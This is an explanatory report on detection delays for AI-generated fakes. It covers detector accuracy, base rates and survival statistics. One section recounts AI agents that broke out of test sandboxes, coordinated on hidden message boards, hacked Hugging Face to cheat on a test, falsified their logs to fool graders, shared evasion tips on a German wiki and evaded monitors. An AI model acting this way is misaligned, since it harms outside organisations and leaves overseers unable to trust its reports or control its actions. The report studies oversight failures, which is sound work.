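The largest test of images comes from Microsoft. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by some 12,500 people who played an online quiz in the first week of August 2024. Players judged whether each of 15 images, shown one at a time, was real or AI-generated, and were right 62% of the time.

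The players recognised 63% of the AI-generated images and about 60% of the real ones. They would have done better by answering "AI" every time, which would have scored about 67% because about two thirds of the images were AI-generated. The three images that players misjudged most often were all real photographs, including one of American troops in Afghanistan that only 12.6% identified correctly.

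Results depend heavily on the material and on who is judging:

- **Portraits:** Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report that 1,667 adults were right about 85% of faces. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties.
- **Evidence photographs:** Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 people on pictures of the kind used in consumer disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. They were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest of the six generators.
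- **News articles:** In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish machine-written articles from human ones.

Groups of practised volunteers do somewhat better, but they can be too suspicious of real media. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members judge whether images and videos are real. The forum was right about 72.3% of 285 posts where the submitter already knew the answer. It missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated items and judged 55 of the 166 real ones to be AI-generated. Most members argued from how the item looked or sounded, and only 4% of the comments that gave reasons tried to trace it to its source.

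### Three text detectors under good conditions

Software detects ordinary AI-written text much better than people do. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of three commercial detectors. The human-written sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each that 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists wrote before ChatGPT existed.

Epoch gave three AI models five passages by each author and asked for a new piece in the same style. It then used a plain prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", to ask each model for a second piece on the same topic. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain passages.

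| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | Plain AI text missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) | Scientific imitations missed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 | 29 |

No detector missed more than 0.7% of the plain text, but on average they missed about 13% of the imitations. Scientific writing was the hardest to catch, perhaps because its conventions leave less room for a personal style. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction. Epoch counted "mixed" authorship verdicts as misses, and a more lenient count would lower Pangram's miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%.

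The test covered only one way of evading detection, and left out paraphrasing software and editing by hand. Published AI text may have been altered in these ways, which could make it harder to detect than Epoch's plain passages. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated. Editing by journalists may explain the disagreement, but so may the study's use of earlier versions of the detectors.

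### New models and unfamiliar writing

A detector can also fail abruptly when a new AI model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained detectors on rewrites by each company's older models and tested them on rewrites by its next one. Detection stayed above 85% for 18 of the 20 new models, but fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Pangram also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

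Training a detector on the new model's output largely fixed its failure to catch that model's text. An institution could therefore catch text it missed on arrival, but only by searching again with an updated detector. It would also need to keep its old detectors, since detectors trained on the latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

False flags can rise just as sharply on unfamiliar writing. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran research detectors on old YouTube and Reddit comments for *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, presented at the ICWSM conference on social media research. The paper gives the cut-off as 1 January 2019, before the language model GPT-2 became public. Its tables label the comments "2019", but almost every flag must be a mistake with either date.

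Three of the detectors, RAIDAR, Ghostbuster and Binoculars, flagged between 9% and 21% of the comments, depending on the channel or forum. A fourth, RADAR, flagged between 40% and 73%. Dutta and colleagues had tuned RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to flag only 1% of human text in their original test data, so the error rate on social media was roughly ten to twenty times that. The detectors flagged at most a slightly larger share of comments from 2024. On CNN's YouTube channel, for example, Ghostbuster's share rose from 17.3% to 17.6%. The 2024 figures are therefore a very poor estimate of how much AI text was there.

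These results are compatible with Epoch's, because the audit included no commercial detectors and many of the comments were much shorter than 500 words. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, found a similar divide, with Pangram making almost no errors while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

### What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

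*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an institution that screens 10,000 items, of which 1% are synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of the synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of the human-made ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 synthetic items and 99 of the 9,900 human-made ones, so only 48% of its flags are correct.

Write p for the share of items that are synthetic, s for the share of those that the detector catches, and f for the share of human items that it wrongly flags. Then:

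Share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is small, even a low f produces many false flags, because nearly all the items were made by humans. The next table keeps p at 1% and s at 90% and varies f.

| Human items wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 15% | 90 | 1,485 | 6% |

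Each rate is plausible for some detector. Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test (0.02%), while the better research detectors typically wrongly flag 15% of old social media comments. Small tests aren't enough to determine which row applies. Even with zero errors on Epoch's 495 human passages, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, and at that rate 40% of the flags in this example would be wrong.

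This is a good reason for institutions to be slow to act on a flag. If half of the flags are wrong, an editor who retracts every flagged paper will punish about as many innocent authors as guilty ones. The accused may also find it hard to contest a flag. Pangram's founder has called the system a black box whose verdicts nobody can trace, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. The Chicago brief suggests that institutions firmly cap false flags at a rate such as 0.5% of human writing (Chicago Booth describes the proposal). But even at that limit, about a third of the flags in the example would be wrong.

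The calculation also shows when quick action is reasonable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its tracks with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total, which implies about 970 submissions. If Pangram's error rate on abstracts also held for these papers, we would expect less than one false flag among them. But the rate may not hold, because Nakajima and Mizuno did not test the detector on full papers.

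### When a second check is cheap

A flag that is right 48% of the time can still be very useful for deciding what to check next. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each item would need nearly 1,700 hours to check all 10,000 items and find the 100 synthetic ones. Checking only the 189 items the detector flags takes about 32 hours and finds 90 of them. Jia and colleagues likewise say that a score may be enough to queue an item for review and still be far too weak for a public accusation.

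This approach suits references well because looking one up takes minutes. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI models as citation checkers, estimates that if 2% of references were fabricated, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. Those flags couldn't establish that a reference was fake, and checking them all by hand would be tedious. The best tool in the test produced four or five false alarms for each real catch, which a journal could manage. Grounded AI's ranking was far more useful for choosing what to check. Nature's reporters used it and found an apparently fake reference in about two of every three publications they checked.

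The second check has to bring in new evidence, though. Suppose a reviewer looks at the 189 flagged items again and is right 62% of the time, like the players of Microsoft's quiz. The reviewer would uphold about 56 of the correct flags and 38 of the false ones. The share of flags that are correct would rise only from 48% to 60%, and the reviewer would wrongly clear about 34 synthetic items. Calling the supposed author or finding the original photograph should work much better.

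A second detector can also help if it makes different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. In the worked example, a second detector with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would leave only about one of the 99 false flags. It could catch the ten synthetic items that the first detector missed only if the institution ran it on everything. The same arithmetic applies to software that monitors AI agents' logs, where serious misconduct is presumably rare too.

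### From accuracy to delay

These accuracy figures do not directly show how long a fake goes undetected. The quiz's players were asked to look for fakes, and they saw far more of them than most people meet in ordinary reading. Kim and colleagues warn that their portrait test, in which half of the images were real, does not measure detection "in the wild". A laboratory test measures how recognisable a fake is, but the delay before detection also depends on how many people see it, whether any of them suspect it, and whether they tell someone who can act.

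The number of readers alone can greatly affect whether a fake is detected. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of recognising it, there is a 90% chance that ten readers will all miss it, but only a 5% chance that 300 will. A fake conference paper with few readers could therefore go undetected for years longer than a viral picture, even if the two were equally hard to recognise. In practice, readers' errors are not independent, because a convincing fake tends to fool most of them, so a large audience will help less than this calculation suggests.

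Good commercial detectors catch more than 99% of plainly prompted text, so poor detectors explain very little of the delay in finding it. When such text stays up for months, it is more likely that nobody ran a detector or that nobody acted on the result. Difficulty of recognition explains more of the delay for imitations, edited text and the output of newly released models, and probably the most for images from the strongest generators. People in Tan and colleagues' study performed at chance on these images, and the four AI models in the study caught only 5.9% of the images from one of these generators.

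But material with obvious traces also survives, such as the papers with leftover chatbot phrases, which an ordinary word search can find. Better detectors would have shortened those delays only if someone had used them and acted on the results. We don't know how common each cause is, because none of these tests used fakes with a known survival time in the field. Running today's detectors on old hoaxes and reviews with recorded removal dates would be a fairly easy way to find out.

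## AI agents whose unauthorised actions went unnoticed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Some agents had been acting without permission for weeks before anyone stopped them. These cases are easier to date than most fakes because software logged the agents' actions, sometimes to the minute. However, most of the dates come from the companies whose agents misbehaved, because those companies hold the logs.

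OpenAI has published the most detailed account of such a case. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how to cheat on a test OpenAI was running. The test, ExploitGym, checks whether an AI model can break into a program through a particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet, but they left messages for one another and got online.

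### From the first message to the public statement

Most of these dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The date Hugging Face shut the agents out comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

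| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | – | 0 |
| About 26 May | One OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board | 14 | 14 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | 32 | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident | 8 | 54 |
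| 8 July | Agents get back online and start a new message board | 3 | 57 |
| 10 July | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials | 2 | 59 |
| 11 July | Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers | 1 | 60 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | 2 | 62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 3 | 65 |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to activity on its own systems | 3 | 68 |
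| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 1 | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 1 | 70 |

An agent in a training run left the first message because it needed a file it could not get. It wrote the message on an internal server that supplied the agents with software, and asked any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the message and began leaving their own, which turned the server into an unofficial message board. An agent had already written a file to the server on 20 April. Counting from that date would add 22 days to every figure in the last column, but OpenAI doesn't describe that file as a message.

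About two weeks after the first message, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without OpenAI's permission. The security incident came 54 days after the first message. If the team understood what it saw, the detection latency was about 14 days, and the agents carried on for about 40 days between detection and the incident.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, about a conference talk by OpenAI employees on 5 August, reported that staff had not noticed the message board for weeks. OpenAI's report, published three weeks after the talk, shows that some staff had noticed it during that time.

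### Who knew, and what they did about it

What the team saw in late May did not reach the leaders handling the July incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, says that these leaders were unaware of the message board. This was a failure of escalation, in which someone recognised a problem but the people able to stop it did not hear about it. OpenAI does not name the team or say whether it told anyone. The summary concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have".

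The next chance came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual network activity. Less than a day earlier, agents had gained administrator access to the server. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

In this case, the software raised the alarm and people found the cause, but they misjudged how serious it was. The test may have made this mistake easier, because ExploitGym agents are supposed to hack, so signs of hacking during a run would not necessarily look wrong. Responders had to work out whether the agents were attacking their assigned target or something else.

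The July security incident began when the agents' heavy activity made the server unavailable late on 4 July. Staff restoring it the next day found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought a replacement online, which also erased the message board. If the agents had been less active, the server might not have failed, and the 54 days could have been longer.

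OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were online again and had started a new board. The repair had removed the old messages, but some of the new agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them later. Unlike a fake review, which does its harm while it is online, an agent's undetected misbehaviour can also affect what the next model learns.

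The new board went unnoticed for 11 days, from 8 to 19 July. OpenAI reports no alert about it and no employee who saw it during that time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack moved much faster than the response. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

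Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents on 13 July, two days after they first extracted secrets from its servers. OpenAI took nine days from that first extraction to realise that its agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the delay as a week, which is correct if counted from the end of the attack.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The agents were still active on OpenAI's systems at the time.

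The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal accounts, and OpenAI says nothing then pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had already found the server name by 17 July, when the two companies first spoke.

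The monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. This correction lag of about five and a half hours would be zero if counted in whole days. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took full control of a machine outside their test environment. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

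OpenAI told Hugging Face about the incident on 20 July and the public on 21 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on its own systems, but a reader could easily have thought OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI first described the May message board publicly in the talk on 5 August, 85 days after the first message and about ten weeks after the internal team saw it. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated project used other people's credentials to write to Hugging Face. This became public 92 days later, in the technical report, and OpenAI does not say when its own staff found out. OpenAI has no evidence that the incident was connected to the July attack.

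### What METR and Redwood Research found

Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the second message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

None of the agents told a human about the attack. The investigators used software to search about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions, for any agent that considered reporting what the others were doing. They found between three and six, none of which made a report. The reasons included that reporting was not the agent's task and that it saw no way to do so. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, so anyone reading the transcripts could have learned of it from the start.

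The agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they considered how to hide from people. This suggests that the 11-day delay came mostly from nobody looking, as with the Margaux Blanchard essays at Business Insider, rather than from concealment.

The evidence for this is limited. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They say the model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could have misled them without their noticing.

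In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had also falsified the record of some of their own actions. The examples were small, obvious tests aimed at fooling the software that the agents expected to grade them. METR could not rule out subtler changes.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two organisations may be referring to different logs, but neither addresses the discrepancy, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before both came out on 26 August. In 2024, the editors of the AI Incident Database raised the concern that someone might corrupt a system's logs. There is now a concrete example in which the AI system did so.

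METR also can't confirm most of the timeline. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own inquiry. The late-May sighting, the decision on 27 June and the alert on 19 July therefore rest on OpenAI's account alone. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Fortune that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access, which gives them a reason to be gentle. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, but stands by its conclusions.

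At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably shut them down. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face closed off access the next day. The attack might have gone further before then if the agents had kept running.

### A German wiki with 15,000 unexplained edits

Another group of OpenAI's agents left its messages in public on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. According to Willison's timeline, which is based on the researchers' report, agents made test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. They used DseWiki for about two months to share ways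 of cheating on tasks and getting round OpenAI's restrictions.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the pages in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They counted more than 15,000 edits. Seetharaman and Satter first reported the incident in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September), 103 days after the first posts on DseWiki.

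In June, the moderator of a German wiki was deleting pages that OpenAI agents had posted, so TNW's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* can't be right that nobody noticed until late August. On 19 June, 26 days after the posts began, one agent warned the others about the clean-up and named a backup page. The moderator had clearly recognised that the pages did not belong there, but it is unknown whether he or she knew that AI agents had written them.

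The deletions did not stop the activity or alert anyone who could stop it. A volunteer who finds junk on an old hobby site will normally just delete it. Volunteers would also have had trouble knowing whom to tell, since nothing on the pages proved which company was responsible.

At first the attribution to OpenAI rested on circumstantial evidence:

- **Names:** About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name.
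- **Servers:** Much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do a great many other customers.
- **Content:** The posts dealt with the kind of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models.
- **Visitors:** The site's logs showed repeated visits from people at OpenAI.

The visits by OpenAI employees are the hardest evidence to explain away, because they had little other reason to look at a forgotten German wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published its story.

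OpenAI has not said when it discovered the agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that company officials had known for weeks. The researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI, and concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI discovered them around late July, roughly two months after the first posts and six weeks before the public heard. This estimate is rough because it relies on the activity having lasted "roughly two months".

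Before the story came out, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, and that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Four people told Reuters that staff who wanted a wider investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. After the story came out, the company described the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and said it was similar to cases it had already disclosed. It also said the industry had no standard for reporting such cases and promised to publish a framework within weeks. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

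The similarity to earlier disclosures is a poor reason for silence. The first message board was on OpenAI's own server, but this one was on someone else's website, and its moderator had to clean up without an explanation.

By 10 September, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of it was unconfirmed, and OpenAI had acknowledged only DseWiki. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web. They did not need to escape, so an alarm that detected only escapes would have missed them.

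### Searches at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its past evaluation runs, according to TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had hacked outside companies. Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, had mistakenly given the models access to the internet. Anthropic said its staff had not noticed at first, and it suspended its cybersecurity testing.

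The search took at most nine days if it began after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic could have searched earlier because it already had the runs on file, but it had no particular reason to until July.

The cases were also very rare, at about one in 47,000 runs if each was a single run. Cases this rare are hard to find even with an accurate detector. A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.02% of harmless runs, the rate at which Pangram misjudged human-written abstracts, would produce about 28 false alarms across the whole set. But people could check that many by hand in a one-off search, which may be why this kind of audit was feasible.

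Neither TNW nor The Philadelphia Inquirer reports when the three intrusions took place, so how long they went undetected cannot be calculated from these accounts. Nor does either outlet report whether the companies that Anthropic's models hacked had noticed anything themselves.

Meta disclosed one case, in which it told a model to hack a fictitious company inside a test environment and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Meta said Irregular's mistake was again the cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer does not say when the intrusion happened or what led Meta to look for it. Meta may have looked after hearing about the problem at a shared contractor, but that is a guess.

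The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models from several companies, reported 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models at around the same time. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. In one case, an Anthropic model invented online identities and used them to press a software developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused. Ordinary code review can stop an agent even if the reviewer never learns that an agent was involved.

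The political consequences fell mainly on OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, and that Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in late August. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and delayed the release of its next major model, Astra.

### Did automated detection ever work?

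According to OpenAI's timeline, automated tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The last alert led OpenAI to stop the test within hours and, the next day, to discover its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The timeline contradicts TNW's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic had found agent breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, "and not once by automated detection".

No automated system at OpenAI is known to have caught the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on 19 July came eight days after the agents first extracted secrets and three days after Hugging Face made the attack public. The agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered it. Without that activity, the link to OpenAI might not have emerged until someone followed up the server name in Hugging Face's records.

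Software may have done better at detection at Hugging Face, the victim. OpenAI credits the detection to Hugging Face's "security team and agents", which suggests that the company's AI agents helped catch the intruders within two days. It is unclear whether software helped in the DseWiki case, because OpenAI has not said how it found out about it.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company tested this on past records after improving the monitors with the incident in mind, so the result is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be.

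Faster alerts would have helped only if the staff had also responded better. In June, the staff had an alert and a correct account of what the agents were doing, but let the test continue. In July, they interrupted the tests to repair the server, but the agents were back online within three days.

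## Estimating how much has not yet been found

Apart from the accounts and exam scripts that researchers planted, nearly every fake and agent incident described so far is on record because somebody found it. The average delay among these cases underestimates the true average, often by a large factor, because the cases that take longest to detect have not been found yet. Statisticians can correct for this, but every correction needs information that a list of discoveries does not contain.

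### Why the cases already found look quick

Suppose that incidents occur at a steady rate for six months and that each has a constant detection hazard, so an old undiscovered incident is as likely to be found tomorrow as a new one. The average incident goes undiscovered for 12 months. At the end of the six months, an investigator collects every incident found so far.

With a constant hazard, the chance that an incident is still undiscovered after *a* months is e^(−a/12), where e is about 2.718. That is 61% for an incident from the first day and almost 100% for one from yesterday. The incidents' ages run evenly from 0 to 6 months, so the share still undiscovered is the average of this chance over that range:

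(1/6) ∫ e^(−a/12) da = 2 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) = 0.79

The investigator therefore has only 21% of the incidents.

An incident with a delay of *t* months can be among them only if it occurred in the first 6 − t months. A one-month delay could have started at any time in the first five months, but a five-month delay must have started in the first month. Each delay therefore counts in proportion to (6 − t) × e^(−t/12), and the average delay in the investigator's collection is:

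∫ t (6 − t) e^(−t/12) dt / ∫ (6 − t) e^(−t/12) dt = 28.2 / 15.3 = 1.8 months

All three integrals run from 0 to 6. The true average is more than six times the observed average of 1.8 months. This gap comes from right truncation, and a bigger sample doesn't correct it, since a million incidents would still average 1.8 months.

The average among found cases also says very little about the true one, as the same calculation shows for other delays.

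| True average delay | Share found by the end of six months | Average delay among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% | 0.8 months |
| 3 months | 57% | 1.4 months |
| 12 months | 21% | 1.8 months |
| 5 years | 5% | 2.0 months |

The found cases in this example average at most two months, a third of the observation period, however long the true average is. If an investigator's average is close to that limit, it mainly reflects the length of the observation period.

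Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the same problem affected estimates of the time from first symptoms to death. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) used records of 304 people in England who had died by 5 April 2020. Their delays averaged 7.1 days, but corrected estimates of the average ranged from 19 to 36 days under one type of curve, depending on the assumed growth rate of infections. Only 2% of the sample had lived more than 30 days after their symptoms began, whereas the corrected estimates for everyone who would eventually die ranged from 21% to 88%. Two types of curve could be similar over the delays in the data but differ greatly over longer ones.

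### Little's law and the hidden stock

A simple rule from the study of queues connects the delay to the number of fakes in circulation. Little's law, which John Little of MIT proved in 1961, gives:

Undiscovered items in circulation = arrival rate × mean time undetected

If 10 new fakes appear each month and each goes undetected for five months on average, 50 undetected fakes are in circulation. Each month's 10 new fakes will spend a total of 50 months undetected, which matches the 50 months of undetected time that 50 fakes in circulation accumulate every month.

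*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) applies the rule to a wine cellar that holds 160 bottles on average and receives eight a month. The average bottle stays for 20 months, and the owner can work this out without recording when she drank any of them, whatever order she drinks them in. For fakes, the rule requires only the mean delay before detection, not the shape of the survival curve. But the mean must include the fakes with very long delays, and the arrival rate must include fakes that nobody has noticed.

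The law in this form also assumes a steady state, in which arrivals and detection have stayed constant long enough for the stock to stop growing. The six-month example is far from a steady state. If 10 incidents occurred each month, 47 of the 60 would still be undiscovered at the end. Using the true average of 12 months, the law gives 10 × 12 = 120, which the stock would approach only after about three years. Using the investigator's 1.8 months, it gives 18.

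*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves a version that is exact over any finite period, even with uneven arrivals. It counts only the waiting that happened within the period. In the example, the incidents had waited 2.6 months on average by the end of the six months, and the average stock over that time was 26. These figures describe the waiting so far, not how long the remaining incidents will last.

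HIV infections in England and Wales came much closer to a steady state. *HIV incidence in men who have sex with men* estimates 2,300 to 2,500 new infections a year among these men and a mean time to diagnosis of 3.2 years by 2010. Little's law gives between 7,400 and 8,000 undiagnosed men, and the study's own estimate is about 7,700. All these numbers come from one model, so the match doesn't independently prove them right.

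HIV researchers can make such estimates because a new diagnosis comes with evidence of how long the person has been infected. The English study used counts of CD4 cells, which fall as untreated HIV progresses. *A New Method for Estimating the Number of Undiagnosed HIV Infected* used patients' testing histories, since a past negative test limits how long an infection can have gone undiagnosed. It estimated that 6% of infected men who have sex with men in the Seattle area were undiagnosed, or at most 11% under a less favourable assumption. Untreated HIV also usually makes people ill enough to see a doctor, but no similar worsening problem prompts anyone to investigate a fake review.

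### When arrivals grow fast

AI-generated content has been growing quickly, which breaks the steady-state assumption. Suppose new fakes double every six months and have reached 10 a month, with a constant hazard and a true mean delay of five months. The growth rate *g* is 0.116 per month, and the stock is:

arrival rate × mean delay / (1 + g × mean delay) = 10 × 5 / 1.58 = 32

The simple law gives 50 with today's arrival rate, which is far too many, and 27 with the past year's average rate of 5.4 a month, which is too few. Eick, Massey and Whitt (1993), in *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue*, show that the stock in such systems follows the arrival rate with a lag. Here, the arrival rate of about four months ago would give the right answer. Kim and Whitt (2013), in *Estimating Waiting Times with the Time-Varying Little's Law*, developed a correction for the reverse problem, estimating the delay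 from the stock, but it requires a record of how arrivals changed, which is usually missing for undetected fakes.

Growth also makes the delays of found items look shorter. In the same example, the fakes discovered this month have an average delay of 3.2 months instead of five, because recent fakes greatly outnumber old ones. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) calls this dynamical bias. When an epidemic shrinks, the same bias raises the average delay. A platform could therefore report that it was finding fakes faster when only the growth in fakes had sped up.

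### Following known cases and correcting for late reports

Survival analysis works well if someone has a full list of the cases, including those still undiscovered. Take 1,000 incidents from the six-month example. The 213 found ones had gone undiscovered for a total of 392 months, and the other 787 had gone undiscovered for 2,165 months so far. With a constant hazard, the estimated mean delay is the total undiscovered time divided by the number of discoveries:

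(392 + 2,165) / 213 = 12.0 months

The 787 cases are censored. Leaving them out gives 1.8 months again, and Charniga and colleagues warn that excluding censored cases is equivalent to right truncation. But including them requires knowing that they exist and when each one began.

The 12-month figure also depends on the hazard never changing. The Kaplan-Meier method, the standard way to draw a survival curve with censored cases, doesn't require a constant hazard, but its curve for these incidents would fall to 61% undiscovered at six months and stop there. *Proximal Survival Analysis for Dependent Left Truncation* (2025) notes that the distribution of delays cannot be known beyond the longest follow-up without further assumptions.

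Epidemiologists use reporting-delay correction, also called nowcasting, to estimate how many cases have occurred but not yet been reported. If 40% of past incidents were reported within a month, 20 reports about last month's incidents suggest that about 50 occurred. The method requires both the event date and the report date for older incidents, tracked long enough to include the slow reports. It also assumes that delays have stayed about the same, which is doubtful when a new detector or a newspaper investigation can expose years of fakes at once.

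*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, applies the correction to news-based records of self-driving car incidents, whose mean reporting delay was 170 days. The analysis corrected only the latest six months, because 95% of observed delays were shorter than that. But if the curve it fitted to the delays is in days, it implies that about 18% of incidents take longer than six months to be reported. The analysis also dropped as invalid any records with delays of more than five years or with reports dated before the incident. Some of the long delays may well have been errors, but a study of late discovery would need to check them, because genuine delays of that length matter most.

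A more basic limit is that the correction can add back only incidents that will reach the database late, not those that will never reach it. In a comparison with compulsory collision reports in California, the two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.12). Shifting one by up to six months in either direction did not produce a significant match, so reporting delay wasn't the main reason they differed.

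### Two searches of the same archive

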